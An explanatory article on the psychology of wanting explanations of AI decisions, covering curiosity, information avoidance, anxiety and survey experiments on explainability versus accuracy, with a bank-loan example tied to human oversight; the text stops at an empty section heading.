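# Why people want explanations of AI decisions: curiosity, anxiety and the value of explanations for oversight

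## What it means to want an explanation of an AI decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applications, rank job candidates and steer cars. Some of the people affected ask why a system decided as it did, while others never ask or leave an explanation unread even when it is one click away. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study what increases or decreases people's desire to know why. Their findings also matter to lawmakers, who rely on explanations to keep people in charge of automated decisions.

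When a bank's AI system marks a loan applicant as high risk and she asks why, she may mean several things. She may want to know which factor counted most against her, such as her income, a missed payment or the length of her credit history. She may want to know why her sister, who earns about the same salary, was marked as low risk. She might care only about what she would have to change to get the loan next year. Or she may be asking about the system itself, and whether a bank should trust it with such decisions at all. The loan officer who sees the same rating can ask all of these questions too, but he asks them to decide whether to follow it.

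### Explanations, contrasts and black boxes

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. By this definition, an explanation of an AI decision answers someone who asks why the system produced its result. Miller classes "what would have to change?" as a how-question, because answering it means altering an input and checking whether the result still follows. The distinction matters little to someone who was refused a loan, because once she knows that a missed payment lowered her score too far, she knows most of what she has to fix.

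A justification, unlike an explanation, argues that a decision is good and need not reveal how the system reached it. If a bank writes that it lends responsibly and that the applicant exceeds its risk limit, it justifies the refusal but explains almost nothing about how the system reached that decision.

Most of the philosophers and psychologists in Miller's survey hold that a why-question always asks why P happened rather than Q, even if the speaker leaves Q out. The literature calls P the fact and Q the foil, and it calls an explanation of this form contrastive. What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. If the applicant means "why high risk rather than low risk?", her modest income may be the answer. If she means "why high risk now, when the same bank approved me last year?", and her income has not changed, citing it does not answer her question, because she had the same income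 when she was approved. The comparison can be between two results for one person, between two people, or between two times. A foil also makes the explainer's job easier, because the answer need only cover what differs between the two cases.

Miller reports the view of the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, with no foil in mind. On this view, they do so mostly out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. In Miller's own account, people seek explanations mainly to learn. They want a stable picture of how a person or thing behaves so that they can predict and influence it, and they tend to ask about events that seem abnormal to them. Miller also cites the psychologist Malle, who argues that people use explanations to create a shared understanding and to change what others believe, feel or do. The person explaining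 can therefore have different aims from the person asking. The applicant wants to understand the refusal, but the bank may want her to accept it, and a convincing explanation could achieve that better than a true one.

She would have trouble telling the difference if the bank uses a black-box system, one whose users cannot see how it gets from input to decision. Hüholt's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, which includes two experiments on explanations of self-driving-car decisions, contrasts such systems with "glass-box" models, which people can inspect directly. For a black box, engineers usually add a separate method that reconstructs the reasons after the decision. The reconstruction may be only approximate, so a reader can find it convincing even if it doesn't match what the system did.

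### Measuring the wish

Explanation demand is the wish for an explanation of a decision. Researchers can't observe this wish directly, so they infer it from what people say, click, read or pay. Stated demand is what people say they want, usually in a survey. Observed demand is what they do when an explanation is available. Hüholt, for example, recorded whether participants clicked to open a free explanation. Reading time adds to this measure because a person can open an explanation and close it two seconds later. Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would give for the explanation, which measures how much they value it.

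Stated and observed demand for explanations can differ because saying yes in a survey is easy, while reading an explanation takes time and effort and may spoil the reader's mood. The survey question also prompts people to consider something they would otherwise not have thought about. An applicant who would tick "I would want to know why" may never look for the link in the bank's letter. Conversely, a person who claims no interest may still press a button that offers an explanation.

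When someone doesn't click to see an explanation of an AI decision, it is hard to know why. Research on medical tests shows a similar problem. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) cites a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18 percent of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Of these, 23 percent said they were afraid of it, so an observer who assumed that fear kept all of them away would have been wrong most of the time, unless many people hid or did not recognise their fear.

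Measuring how much people will pay for information can separate the cases better, because some people will pay to avoid it. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the type 1 virus, and 16 percent did so for type 2, which most participants considered more serious. Laziness cannot explain why they paid to avoid a result.

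### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

The experiments on AI explanations take much of their theory of curiosity from the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) objected that earlier writers had not worked out which situations make people curious. Nor had they explained why curiosity is intense but short-lived, goes together with impulsive behaviour and so often ends in disappointment. He proposed that curiosity is a form of deprivation. It arises when people perceive an information gap between what they know and what they want to know, and it drives them to close the gap much as hunger drives them to eat. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, later added a second motive, discovery, which helps to explain why curiosity is not always unpleasant.

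Attention is central to this theory, because people are ignorant of many things that never bother them. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, therefore define an information gap as a question that a person is aware of but can't answer with certainty. They name three things that direct attention to a question. Importance is how much the person's well-being could differ depending on the answer, whether or not they can act on it. Salience is how strongly the situation highlights the question. Surprise is how much new information changes what the person believed.

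Five online experiments with 2,361 participants tested when people want information that has no practical use, either the answer to a riddle or their own score on a test. People were keener to find out when the question seemed more important and when the gap in their knowledge had opened more recently. They were also keener to learn their test scores when they expected good news.

Experiments on AI decisions mostly measure state curiosity, the momentary wish to know something, rather than the lasting trait of being a curious person. A bare verdict of "high risk" can create a large information gap for an applicant who expected approval, but only a small one for an applicant who expected refusal and thinks she knows the cause, even though she knows no more about the system than the first.

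### Why people turn down free information

In their 2017 review, Golman and colleagues assembled a large body of evidence that people sometimes avoid useful information. Investors check their portfolios less when the stock market has fallen. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, decline the genetic test that would help them decide whether to have children. These findings are evidence against economists' long-standing view that information is valuable only to the extent that it leads to better decisions. On that view, information can be worthless but, leaving aside bargaining and similar situations, never harmful, because anybody can ignore a useless fact.

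Golman and colleagues use the term "information avoidance" for cases where a person knows that information exists and would decline it even if getting it took no money, time or effort. By this definition, an applicant who never noticed the link to the explanation is not avoiding information, and neither is a busy loan officer who skips the explanation to save time.

Hüholt borrows a list of three motives for avoidance from Sweeny and other psychologists. Information may threaten a person's cherished belief about themselves, other people or the world. It may require them to do something difficult or unwelcome. Or it may cause a bad feeling or end a good one. All three motives could keep the loan applicant from clicking, since she thinks of herself as careful with money, suspects that the explanation would force her to deal with an old debt, and is having a pleasant evening. Sweeny and colleagues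 suspected that the third motive, regulating feelings, is the most common.

A separate literature on threats to beliefs starts from the theory of cognitive dissonance. People feel uneasy when their beliefs conflict with each other or with information they encounter. This unease is called dissonance discomfort, and one way to escape it is to avoid the conflicting information. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which German managers decided individually whether a hypothetical firm should relocate, then met in groups of five and could request further arguments for and against. Every group requested more arguments that supported the majority's view than arguments that opposed it. This preference was strongest in groups that agreed unanimously from the start, although a good objection would have been most useful to them.

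Psychologists distinguish accuracy motivation, the aim of reaching the correct conclusion, from defence motivation, the aim of protecting a conclusion one already holds. For AI decisions, much may depend on whether the AI's decision matches the one the person had already made (the papers call this match decision congruence). Suppose the loan officer had judged the applicant creditworthy before he saw the system's mark. Accuracy motivation gives him a reason to open the explanation, which might show him something he missed, while defence motivation gives him a reason to leave it closed.

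Golman and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in avoidance theory as a general account of behaviour. Some of its simplest models assume that a disappointment hurts more than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases. These models imply that people should nearly always avoid information they cannot use, but people plainly do not. In one experiment, participants paid to learn a fact even though the same choice was best whatever the fact turned out to be.

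### Putting curiosity and avoidance into one sum

The 2021 paper by Golman and colleagues offers a way to fit both tendencies into one calculation. In simplified notation, the desire for an answer is

D = Σ p(A) · U(after learning A) − U(now),

where A stands for each possible answer, p(A) for the probability that the person currently gives to it, and U for how well off the person is, which depends on their beliefs and on how much attention they pay to them. A person seeks the answer if D is positive and avoids it if D is negative.

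A hypothetical example shows why the formula has to include attention. The applicant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her own missed payments caused the refusal, a thought worth −10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that a credit agency mixed up her file, a thought worth +5. Apart from anything she could do with the answer, not knowing is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4 to her. If she reads the explanation, she will end up at either −10 or +5, and the average weighted by the same probabilities is again −4. Reading makes no difference on average, so feelings alone give her no reason to avoid it.

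Fresh news, however, is hard to put out of one's mind. Suppose that either answer would take up twice as much of her attention as the open question does now. The average becomes −8, and reading leaves her 4 points worse off. If she had put the chance of a mix-up at 80 percent, the open question would be worth +2 to her and the answer +4 on average, so she would want to read. The same person can therefore avoid an explanation when she fears the worst and look for it when she is hopeful. Curiosity here is the discomfort of not knowing, which the answer would remove. If relief from that discomfort is worth more than 4 points to the pessimistic applicant, she reads anyway.

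### Three values of information

In a better-known framework, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that people estimate how a piece of information would affect their actions, feelings and understanding, and combine the three estimates into a single value (*How people decide what they want to know*, 2020). They call the components instrumental, hedonic and cognitive utility, and each can be positive, zero or negative. In the terms of the 2021 model, the desire to dwell on good news has hedonic value and curiosity has cognitive value.

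*Would You Want to Know?*, a shorter piece by Sharot and Sunstein for a general audience, illustrates the calculation with a family story. In 1976, doctors told Sunstein's mother that her husband had a fatal brain tumour, and she kept it from him. Knowing would have made him miserable, would not have let him do anything about the illness, and would hardly have improved his understanding of himself or the world. The calculation therefore favoured not telling him.

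For the loan applicant the entries could look like this:

| Value of the explanation | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for action | It names a debt that she can pay off before applying again | It names her age, which she cannot change | It reveals a problem that she would then have to declare to other lenders |
| Effect on feelings | She expects to learn that the refusal was not her fault | She no longer needs the loan and does not mind | She expects to read that she handled her money badly |
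| Effect on understanding | It clears up why her sister got a loan and she did not | It repeats what she already knew | It lists forty weighted factors and leaves her more confused than before |

Whether an applicant reads the explanation depends on the total and on how much weight she gives each row. If she expects to find a debt that she can pay off, she may read it even though she dreads it. If she believes that nothing can be done, curiosity is her only reason to read it. The loan officer's entries differ because his own credit is not at stake. He has less to fear, but the explanation could still embarrass him by showing that he misjudged the case.

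Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the framework in five studies with 543 participants. In one study, people imagined that their family and friends had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence or unreliability, and said how much they would like to see each rating. They also said how useful the rating would be, how they would feel if they knew it and if they never did, and how often they thought about the trait. Usefulness, feelings and frequency of thought all predicted the wish to know, and a model with all three fitted the answers of the 80 people in the analysis better than thirteen alternatives. Feelings were the dominant motive for 27.5 percent of the participants, frequency of thought for about 26 percent and usefulness for 20 percent, while the rest had no dominant motive.

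That is reasonable support for the framework as a description of what people say they want to know, but weaker support for it as a description of what they do, because nobody in this study had a real rating to open. How often a person thinks about a trait is also a rather loose measure of how much the information would improve their understanding.

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, apply the three values to AI and argue that users misjudge each of them in predictable ways. People who trust a system because it is usually right see little use in checking its reasons. Others skip the passages on a financial assistant's limitations because these would worry them, and someone who has used an assistant for weeks may wrongly believe they already know how it works. This is a position paper without its own data, so these are hypotheses about AI users, though well-established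 findings on other kinds of information support them.

### Two predictions about anxiety

The theories agree that curiosity should make people want explanations, but they support opposite predictions about anxiety. Not knowing is unpleasant, so a worried applicant might open the explanation to end the uncertainty, and more anxiety would then increase demand for explanations. But the explanation may also contain what she is worried about, in which case more anxiety would reduce demand.

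Part of the conflict disappears once we separate present anxiety from anticipated anxiety. The applicant may be anxious now because she does not know why the bank refused her, and she may also expect to feel anxious when she reads the explanation. The first gives her a reason to read it and the second a reason not to, and she can feel both at once. Hüholt asked participants how they felt at the thought of reading the explanation, which concerns anticipated anxiety, and therefore predicted avoidance. In the first of the two self-driving-car experiments, curiosity predicted clicks well and anxiety predicted them poorly.

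Medical research gives some guidance on when people seek information and when they avoid it. Golman and colleagues cite a study in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or fading. This fits the avoidance prediction. But people are more willing to find out when they can act on the result. In another study they report, between 33 and 47 percent of people were willing to be tested for a condition when there was no treatment, compared with between 80 and 93 percent when there was one.

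People may also misjudge how knowing something will affect them. Golman and colleagues point to patients who had bowel surgery. Over the next six months, patients whose operation was irreversible grew happier, until they were about as content as the general population, while those whose operation might still be reversed grew more miserable. These patients were not avoiding information, so the parallel with an unread explanation is loose. But their experience suggests that being certain of a bad outcome can be easier to live with than uncertainty, and that people who avoid an answer to spare their feelings sometimes end up feeling worse.

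### Why oversight depends on demand

Human oversight means that a person checks an AI's decisions and has the power to question or overrule them. Rules that require explanations, such as those in European data protection law, assume that somebody will open the explanation, read it carefully and act on what it reveals. Hüholt observes that policymakers and designers often leave the first of these assumptions unstated. A high average rate of opening explanations would not show that oversight works, because oversight depends on people reading the explanations of bad decisions in particular. If the loan officer opens explanations when he is curious but skips them when they might prove him wrong, the bank can record plenty of reading and still miss the refusals he should have overturned. Whether people say they want explanations, whether they take them when offered, and whether having them helps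 to catch bad decisions are therefore separate questions.

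## What makes people ask "why": experiments on everyday questions

Psychologists have tested the desire for explanations most thoroughly with questions unrelated to AI, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours a drink over them. People never ask most of the questions they could. Hardly anyone wonders why a particular tree is 57 feet tall, though someone who thought that species grew no taller than 50 feet might. In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), the psychologists Liquin and Lombrozo investigate what triggers "explanation-seeking curiosity", their name for the state that moves a person to look for an explanation.

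They divide the candidate triggers into two kinds. Backward-looking triggers depend on how an observation fits what a person already believes. The observation may be surprising or new, or the person may not know the reason for it. Forward-looking triggers are expectations about the answer, such as that it will teach the person something or be useful later. Earlier experiments had concentrated on backward-looking triggers, which could be enough on their own. If surprise is a good enough sign that there is something to learn, people don't need to estimate separately how much they will learn, and ratings of expected learning should add nothing once we know how surprised a person is.

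### What the participants saw and rated

In the first of the three studies, 195 adults each saw eight of forty "why" questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Participants rated how curious they were about each answer on a seven-point scale, and rated the question on 13 possible triggers, in random order. After a short arithmetic task, they picked three of the eight questions and read the answers, so the study measured both how curious they said they were and which answers they chose to read.

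Forum questions have already interested someone enough to ask them, so studying them alone could hide what separates them from questions nobody asks. For their second study, with 187 people, Liquin and Lombrozo therefore added questions built from a database of word relations, such as "Why are dogs a type of canine?" In one part of the third study, 234 people rated either new forum questions or trivia questions. In the other, 251 people rated questions that Reddit users had posted under photographs. For example, one user asked why only one of the two dogs in a photograph of a snowy hill was on a leash.

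### Expecting to learn, and being surprised

The table gives the third study's coefficients for "why" and factual questions combined. A coefficient of 0.26 means that curiosity was 0.26 standard deviations higher when a trigger rating was one standard deviation higher, with the other ratings held constant.

| What participants rated | Forum and trivia questions | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|
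| The answer would teach me something new | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| There is something to learn from the answer, even for those who know it | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| The answer would be useful to me in the future | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The question concerns something surprising | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| The question concerns something new to me | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| I am not confident that I know the answer | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| The subject does not fit my beliefs about the world | −0.08 | −0.07 |
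| The subject is negative | −0.04 | no significant effect |

The three strongest predictors of curiosity were the same in the first two studies, and all three were forward-looking. In the first study, the backward-looking triggers alone accounted for 21 percent of the variation in curiosity. Adding the forward-looking ones raised this to 51 percent, so surprise is a poor substitute for the expectation of learning when predicting curiosity.

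The 51 percent probably makes the theory look stronger than it is, however, because the same person gave all the ratings for a question in one sitting, and "this would teach me something new" is close in meaning to "I am curious about this". The choice of answers is a harder test. A curiosity rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of choosing a question by 1.69. The triggers accounted for much less of the variation in choices, 5 percent without the forward-looking ones and 9 percent with them. Some of that drop is to be expected, since a yes-or-no choice carries less information than a seven-point rating. But expected usefulness, one of the best predictors of how curious people said they were, did not significantly predict their choices once the other ratings were held constant. Expected learning did (it multiplied the odds by 1.44), and so did surprise (1.17) and not knowing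 the answer (1.26).

Liquin and Lombrozo also looked for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Among "why" questions they found three: expectations of learning, expectations of using the answer beyond the case at hand (which they call "export"), and a backward-looking group made up mainly of surprise and novelty. These are the coefficients for each group as a predictor of curiosity:

| Group of triggers | Second study | Third study, forum questions | Third study, photographs |
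|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Export | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Backward-looking | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The researchers had classed not knowing the answer as backward-looking, but it fell into the learning group. People seem to treat a gap in their knowledge as a sign that they could learn something, so the results do not count against the information gap theory. The theory also predicts that curiosity falls again when the gap is too large, and all the data sets showed a slight bend of this kind.

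Surprise and novelty mattered most for the photographs, which participants were seeing for the first time. An AI system's decision is more like one of those photographs than like a familiar fact, such as rust being red, so surprise may matter more for AI decisions than it did for most of these questions.

The philosopher Stephen Grimm proposed that we feel a need for explanation when we can easily imagine that things had gone differently. In the first two studies, how easily people could imagine this did not predict their curiosity. This result bears on Miller's account of explanation, in which every "why" question contrasts what happened with something that did not. Contrasts may still determine what counts as a good answer, as Miller holds, without determining how badly people want one. The studies also used a crude measure, a single question about imagining a different world.

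These studies are correlational, so curiosity might lead people to expect an answer worth having, rather than that expectation making them curious. The questions also did not concern the participants' own lives, so the finding that negative subjects aroused no extra curiosity is weak evidence about how curious a loan applicant would be after her bank turned her down.

### Can people tell what they will learn?

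If expected learning drives curiosity, people must judge how much an explanation will teach them before they have read it. Lombrozo and Liquin, in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (2023), argue that being selective in this way helps people learn in a complex world, but they accept that the judgments behind it are imperfect. For example, people greatly overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms such as zippers until someone asks them to explain one. This overconfidence could keep people from asking about a system even when an explanation would help them.

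People can make similar errors after reading an explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that people's satisfaction with an explanation depends mainly on how much they think they have learned, whether or not they are right. A fluent but inaccurate account of an AI decision could therefore satisfy readers' curiosity and stop them from looking further.

### Needing an explanation without being curious

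People can agree that something demands an explanation without caring to hear it. In an earlier paper, Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* (2018), asked 72 people to rate how far each of eight "why" questions "demands an explanation", and then let them choose three to have answered. The ratings predicted the choices, even after the researchers allowed for how well people thought they already knew the answers. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of choosing a question by about 20 percent. (The paper gives the increase as 120 percent, but its coefficient of 0.18 corresponds to odds 1.2 times as high.)

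A second study asked 74 people to rate both their curiosity and the need for explanation, along with eleven possible causes. The researchers repeated it with 98 others. Taken one at a time, these ratings had the strongest links with need for explanation:

| What participants rated | Second study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requires special expertise | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| The answer would teach me something new | 0.43 | 0.47 |
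| The answer is likely to be simple | −0.43 | −0.38 |
| The answer would be useful to me in the future | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| The claim is surprising | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Each coefficient comes from a separate calculation, so their sizes cannot be compared with those for curiosity above. To compare need for explanation and curiosity directly, the researchers grouped the ratings and used the groups to predict both. A need for expertise predicted need for explanation more strongly than it predicted curiosity, while expected learning and usefulness predicted curiosity more strongly. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people say something demands an explanation when an expert has the knowledge, whereas they can often satisfy curiosity by looking or trying things out themselves.

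The difference matters for surveys about AI, because a respondent who agrees that a bank's system should explain its refusals may mean only that outsiders could never work out the reasons on their own.

### Wanting certainty and wanting good news

Researchers at Columbia University ran an experiment in which information could be good or bad news, unlike answers to "why" questions about ice cubes. On each trial, the 257 participants saw two lotteries, and a computer drew one prize from each and added the two together to get the participant's winnings. Participants could look at one prize straight away but had no influence on either, so the information had no practical use.

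Suppose that one lottery pays between 130 and 290 points, 210 on average, and the other between 260 and 340, 300 on average. Someone who wants to know the total as precisely as possible should look at the first prize, because the remaining uncertainty then spans only 80 points instead of 160. Someone who wants to enjoy good news should look at the second. By varying the averages, the researchers could estimate the strength of each motive for every participant from the equation

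log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · d,

where P is the probability of looking at the wider lottery and d is the amount by which its average prize exceeds that of the narrower one. A positive a shows a wish to reduce uncertainty, and a positive b shows a preference for looking at the better prize.

About half the participants (49 percent) cared about both uncertainty and the better prize. Another 17 percent cared only about uncertainty and 18 percent only about the better prize, while 5 percent followed neither pattern. Most of the rest had one of the two preferences reversed. The two leading theories that the researchers tested had predicted that only uncertainty about the total would matter, so the average prize would make no difference.

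When the lotteries imposed losses instead, about half of 140 participants preferred to look at the smaller expected loss, but 17 percent leaned towards the larger one. Among the 43 people who faced losses before gains, the preference for better news was too weak to detect. Avoiding bad news therefore seems to depend more on circumstances than enjoying good news does. Some participants also completed personality questionnaires, including scales for anxiety and curiosity, but none of these predicted either motive when the prizes were gains. This is a reason to measure how curious people feel at the time (state curiosity) as well as how curious they generally are (trait curiosity).

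Learning about a prize is different from getting an explanation, and the stakes here were small, with 500 points worth a dollar. Still, the same two motives could operate when an explanation mixes welcome and unwelcome reasons. An applicant might want to know why the bank refused her but read first, or only, the part that lists what counted in her favour.

### Curiosity about what people already believe

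What people know also affects which questions occur to them. In *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as football, dating and personal finance. They used a language model to extract about 15 million cause-and-effect pairs from posts and comments written between 2020 and 2022. They built a network from these pairs for each community, with arrows from causes to effects, and compared the networks with the "why" questions that users posted in 2023.

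On average, 91.7 percent of the nouns in the new questions already appeared in the community's network. Nouns were more likely to appear in questions if they served more often as causes than as effects, had many connections, or were positive. In the dating community, over 18 percent of positive nouns appeared in "why" questions, compared with 10 percent of negative ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that people's curiosity builds on their existing beliefs, and that people are more curious about causes, central ideas and good things.

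The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. A network built from three years of conversation will contain most of a community's common nouns, and those nouns will appear in most questions, whatever makes people curious. Word frequency could also explain the connection with central ideas. Positive nouns don't necessarily show a preference for asking about good things, since "friend" also appears in "Why did my friend betray me?" The networks also describe communities, so they cannot show that any individual asked about something because of what that person believed. The data do support the more modest claim that people mostly ask about things they already have words and some causal ideas for. For example, someone who has never heard of a credit score is unlikely to ask how it affected her application.

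### A checklist for users of AI systems

Hoffman and colleagues carried the study of curiosity over to AI with a short questionnaire, the Curiosity Checklist. It appeared in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and again, with the same items, in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Existing questionnaires did not suit their purpose because they treat curiosity as a personality trait and ask, for example, whether a person likes discovering new places. The checklist goes to users at the moment they request an explanation and asks for their reasons. They can tick any of six, saying that they want to know:

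- what the AI just did
- whether they understand the system correctly
- what the AI will do next
- why it did not decide differently
- what it would have done if something had been different
- what they missed, because the AI surprised them

XAITK's *Curiosity Checklist*, a page in a toolkit for researchers on explainable AI, is meant to show quickly why a user wants an explanation. Developers can use the answers to tailor explanations or to find the parts of a system that need explaining better. Researchers can also count the ticks to measure the depth of a user's curiosity. That measure is questionable, because a user who badly wants one question answered scores lower than a user who ticks everything with little interest.

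The answers may also reveal explanations that stifle curiosity. According to Hoffman and colleagues, an explanation can do this when it gives too much detail, leaves too much unresolved or makes people feel ignorant. Liquin and Lombrozo found that people were more curious about questions whose answers they expected to be complex, but their participants had not yet read the answers. Both claims could be true, since people may be attracted by the prospect of a complicated explanation but give up when they read it.

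The checklist has a more basic limitation for studying demand for explanations, because only people who have already asked for one fill it in. Researchers can use it to sort those people's reasons, but not to learn why others did not ask. It also has no item for wanting to get a better decision next time or for hoping to hear good news.

Nobody appears to have validated the checklist. In 2023 Hoffman and colleagues wrote that they had tested their measures only in small, targeted studies and called for proper psychometric research, but they gave no results for the checklist. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists it alongside eye tracking as a measure of curiosity, which shows that other researchers have taken it up, though not that it works. Researchers could test it by offering users several explanations after they fill in the checklist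 and seeing whether the items they tick predict which explanations they open and how long they spend reading them.

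## How stakes change what the public says it wants: survey experiments

Surveys can also reach people who never ask an AI system for its reasons, whom the Curiosity Checklist misses. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, most of them without training in computer science. The researchers chose to measure what people said they wanted, because few people could yet choose between AI systems that differed mainly in how explainable they were. The answers date from April 2019 to August 2021, before ChatGPT, so most participants were judging technology they had hardly used.

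### Twenty uses of AI

In the first study, 170 Americans each read about twenty uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients, reviewing parole and organising photographs. The researchers told them that an AI is explainable if someone can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Participants then rated how important it was for each AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for parole, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures.

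Half of the participants read that the AI recommended something to a person, such as a diagnosis to a doctor, and the other half read that it decided on the person's behalf. The median rating was 4 in both groups. This is only weak evidence that the AI's independence makes no difference. The results are also compatible with a moderate effect, in which letting the AI decide raised the odds of a higher rating by as much as 67 percent. The doctor also appeared in both versions of the diagnosis example, so participants may hardly have noticed the change.

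Nussberger and colleagues repeated the survey with samples that matched the American and British populations in age, sex and ethnicity. They replaced "explainable" with "understandable" to check that the result did not depend on the wording. Nine people who did not know the hypotheses sorted the AI uses by how much was at stake and by whether the AI was allocating something scarce. Respondents' ratings averaged about 3.7 in both countries and were much higher for high-stakes uses.

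These surveys could not separate stakes from scarcity, because almost every use that involved a scarce resource also had high stakes. The researchers ran an experiment with 84 Americans and five decisions: who gets a flu vaccine, whom rescuers help first after a hurricane, which insurance claims to pay, whom to hire and which standby passengers get a seat. Each decision came in four versions; for example, the flu could be mild or deadly, and the vaccine plentiful or scarce. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were on the five-point scale.

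| Participants | High stakes compared with low | Scarce resource compared with none or plenty |
|---|---|---|
| 258 Americans, twenty-odd uses of AI | 1.49 | 0.58 |
| 246 Britons, the same uses | 1.52 | 0.57 |
| 84 Americans, five decisions in four versions | 0.85 | 0.49 |

In the experiment, stakes and scarcity each raised the ratings, and the effect of one did not depend on the other. The stakes effect was smaller than in the surveys, as one would expect, since a parole board and a photo album differ in many ways besides the stakes. Nussberger and colleagues attribute the scarcity effect to fairness. When there aren't enough vaccines or jobs for everyone, people want to check that those who went without were treated properly. On this account, an applicant who misses one of the last places in a cheap loan scheme has a reason to ask why, even if the sum is small.

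In an exploratory experiment with a medical decision, the researchers found no difference in how much people cared about explanations between those who imagined being the patient and those who imagined being responsible for the decision.

### What people would give up for an explanation

Doubt about an AI's accuracy accounts for little of people's stated demand for explanations. Nussberger and colleagues tested this by asking 261 Americans to rate how important explanations were for systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent accurate. Ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but still averaged at least 3.72 for the most accurate system.

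Accurate systems are sometimes harder to explain, however, so someone may have to choose between accuracy and explainability. In the next study, 112 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that made people rate explanations as more important.

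The two results are compatible. A deadlier flu gives people more reason to want an explanation of who gets the vaccine, but also more reason to want the right people to get it, and the second wish seems to grow faster. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for answers that people obtain without understanding them. Nussberger and colleagues warn that their participants were most willing to take on such debt where unforeseen consequences would do the most harm.

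The effects of stakes and scarcity were smaller in a larger study of 1,344 Americans, where each participant saw only one combination of the two and so couldn't compare a deadly flu with a mild one. The overall lean towards accuracy was almost as strong as before (−0.32 compared with −0.36, where zero means indifference). But the extra lean from high stakes fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and the extra lean from scarcity fell from 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers called the remaining effects extremely small. When they stopped mentioning that stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity no longer had a significant effect.

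Participants also varied widely around the average. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, more than four times the average lean, so many participants must have preferred the explainable system.

The slider probably favoured accuracy because its explainable end stood for a system that is never right, and explanations of such a system's decisions would have little value. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. Participants could also take the accuracy for granted because the researchers had stipulated it. An applicant has to rely on the bank's claim that its system is accurate, and asking for reasons is one of the few ways she can test that claim.

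### Later tests of the trade-off

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered a more realistic choice in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. They asked 468 people, most of them in Britain, to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation. One system was right 75 percent of the time and fully transparent, another was right 85 percent of the time and partly transparent, and the third was right 95 percent of the time and not transparent. Depending on the group, the system would detect an eye disease, screen job applicants, score borrowers or pick offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

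The overall preference for accuracy disappeared. The mean and spread of the choices imply that roughly a third of the participants chose each system, so about one in three accepted 25 errors in 100 instead of 5 in return for full transparency. Their answers are probably a better guide to real decisions than those from the slider, because these participants were not choosing between perfection and uselessness.

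People's choices still depended on what the system was used for. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for the eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as for criminal justice. Higher stakes may explain this, but Hunsicker and colleagues suggest it could also be because people do not expect to understand medical reasoning even when someone explains it. A rejected loan applicant can act on learning that a missed payment counted against her, while a patient may not know what to do with a list of features in a retinal scan. The experimental conditions together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in choices, so most of the disagreement between participants had other causes.

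In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) described three equally accurate AI systems to 150 Americans. One could not reveal how it reached its decisions. The other two gave truthful explanations, but one reasoned in ways that people might find foreign, while the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority preferred this human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. People were least likely to have any preference for predicting the weather or scheduling a meeting.

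These answers fit the stakes effect from 2022. They also suggest that people want reasons they can follow, and that fewer would be satisfied with a truthful explanation that was foreign to the way they think. But the descriptions were not neutral, because few people would turn down an adviser described as thoughtful and informed. When Keswani and colleagues asked what mattered in self-driving cars and kidney allocation, most participants still called accuracy essential.

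### Who says they want explanations

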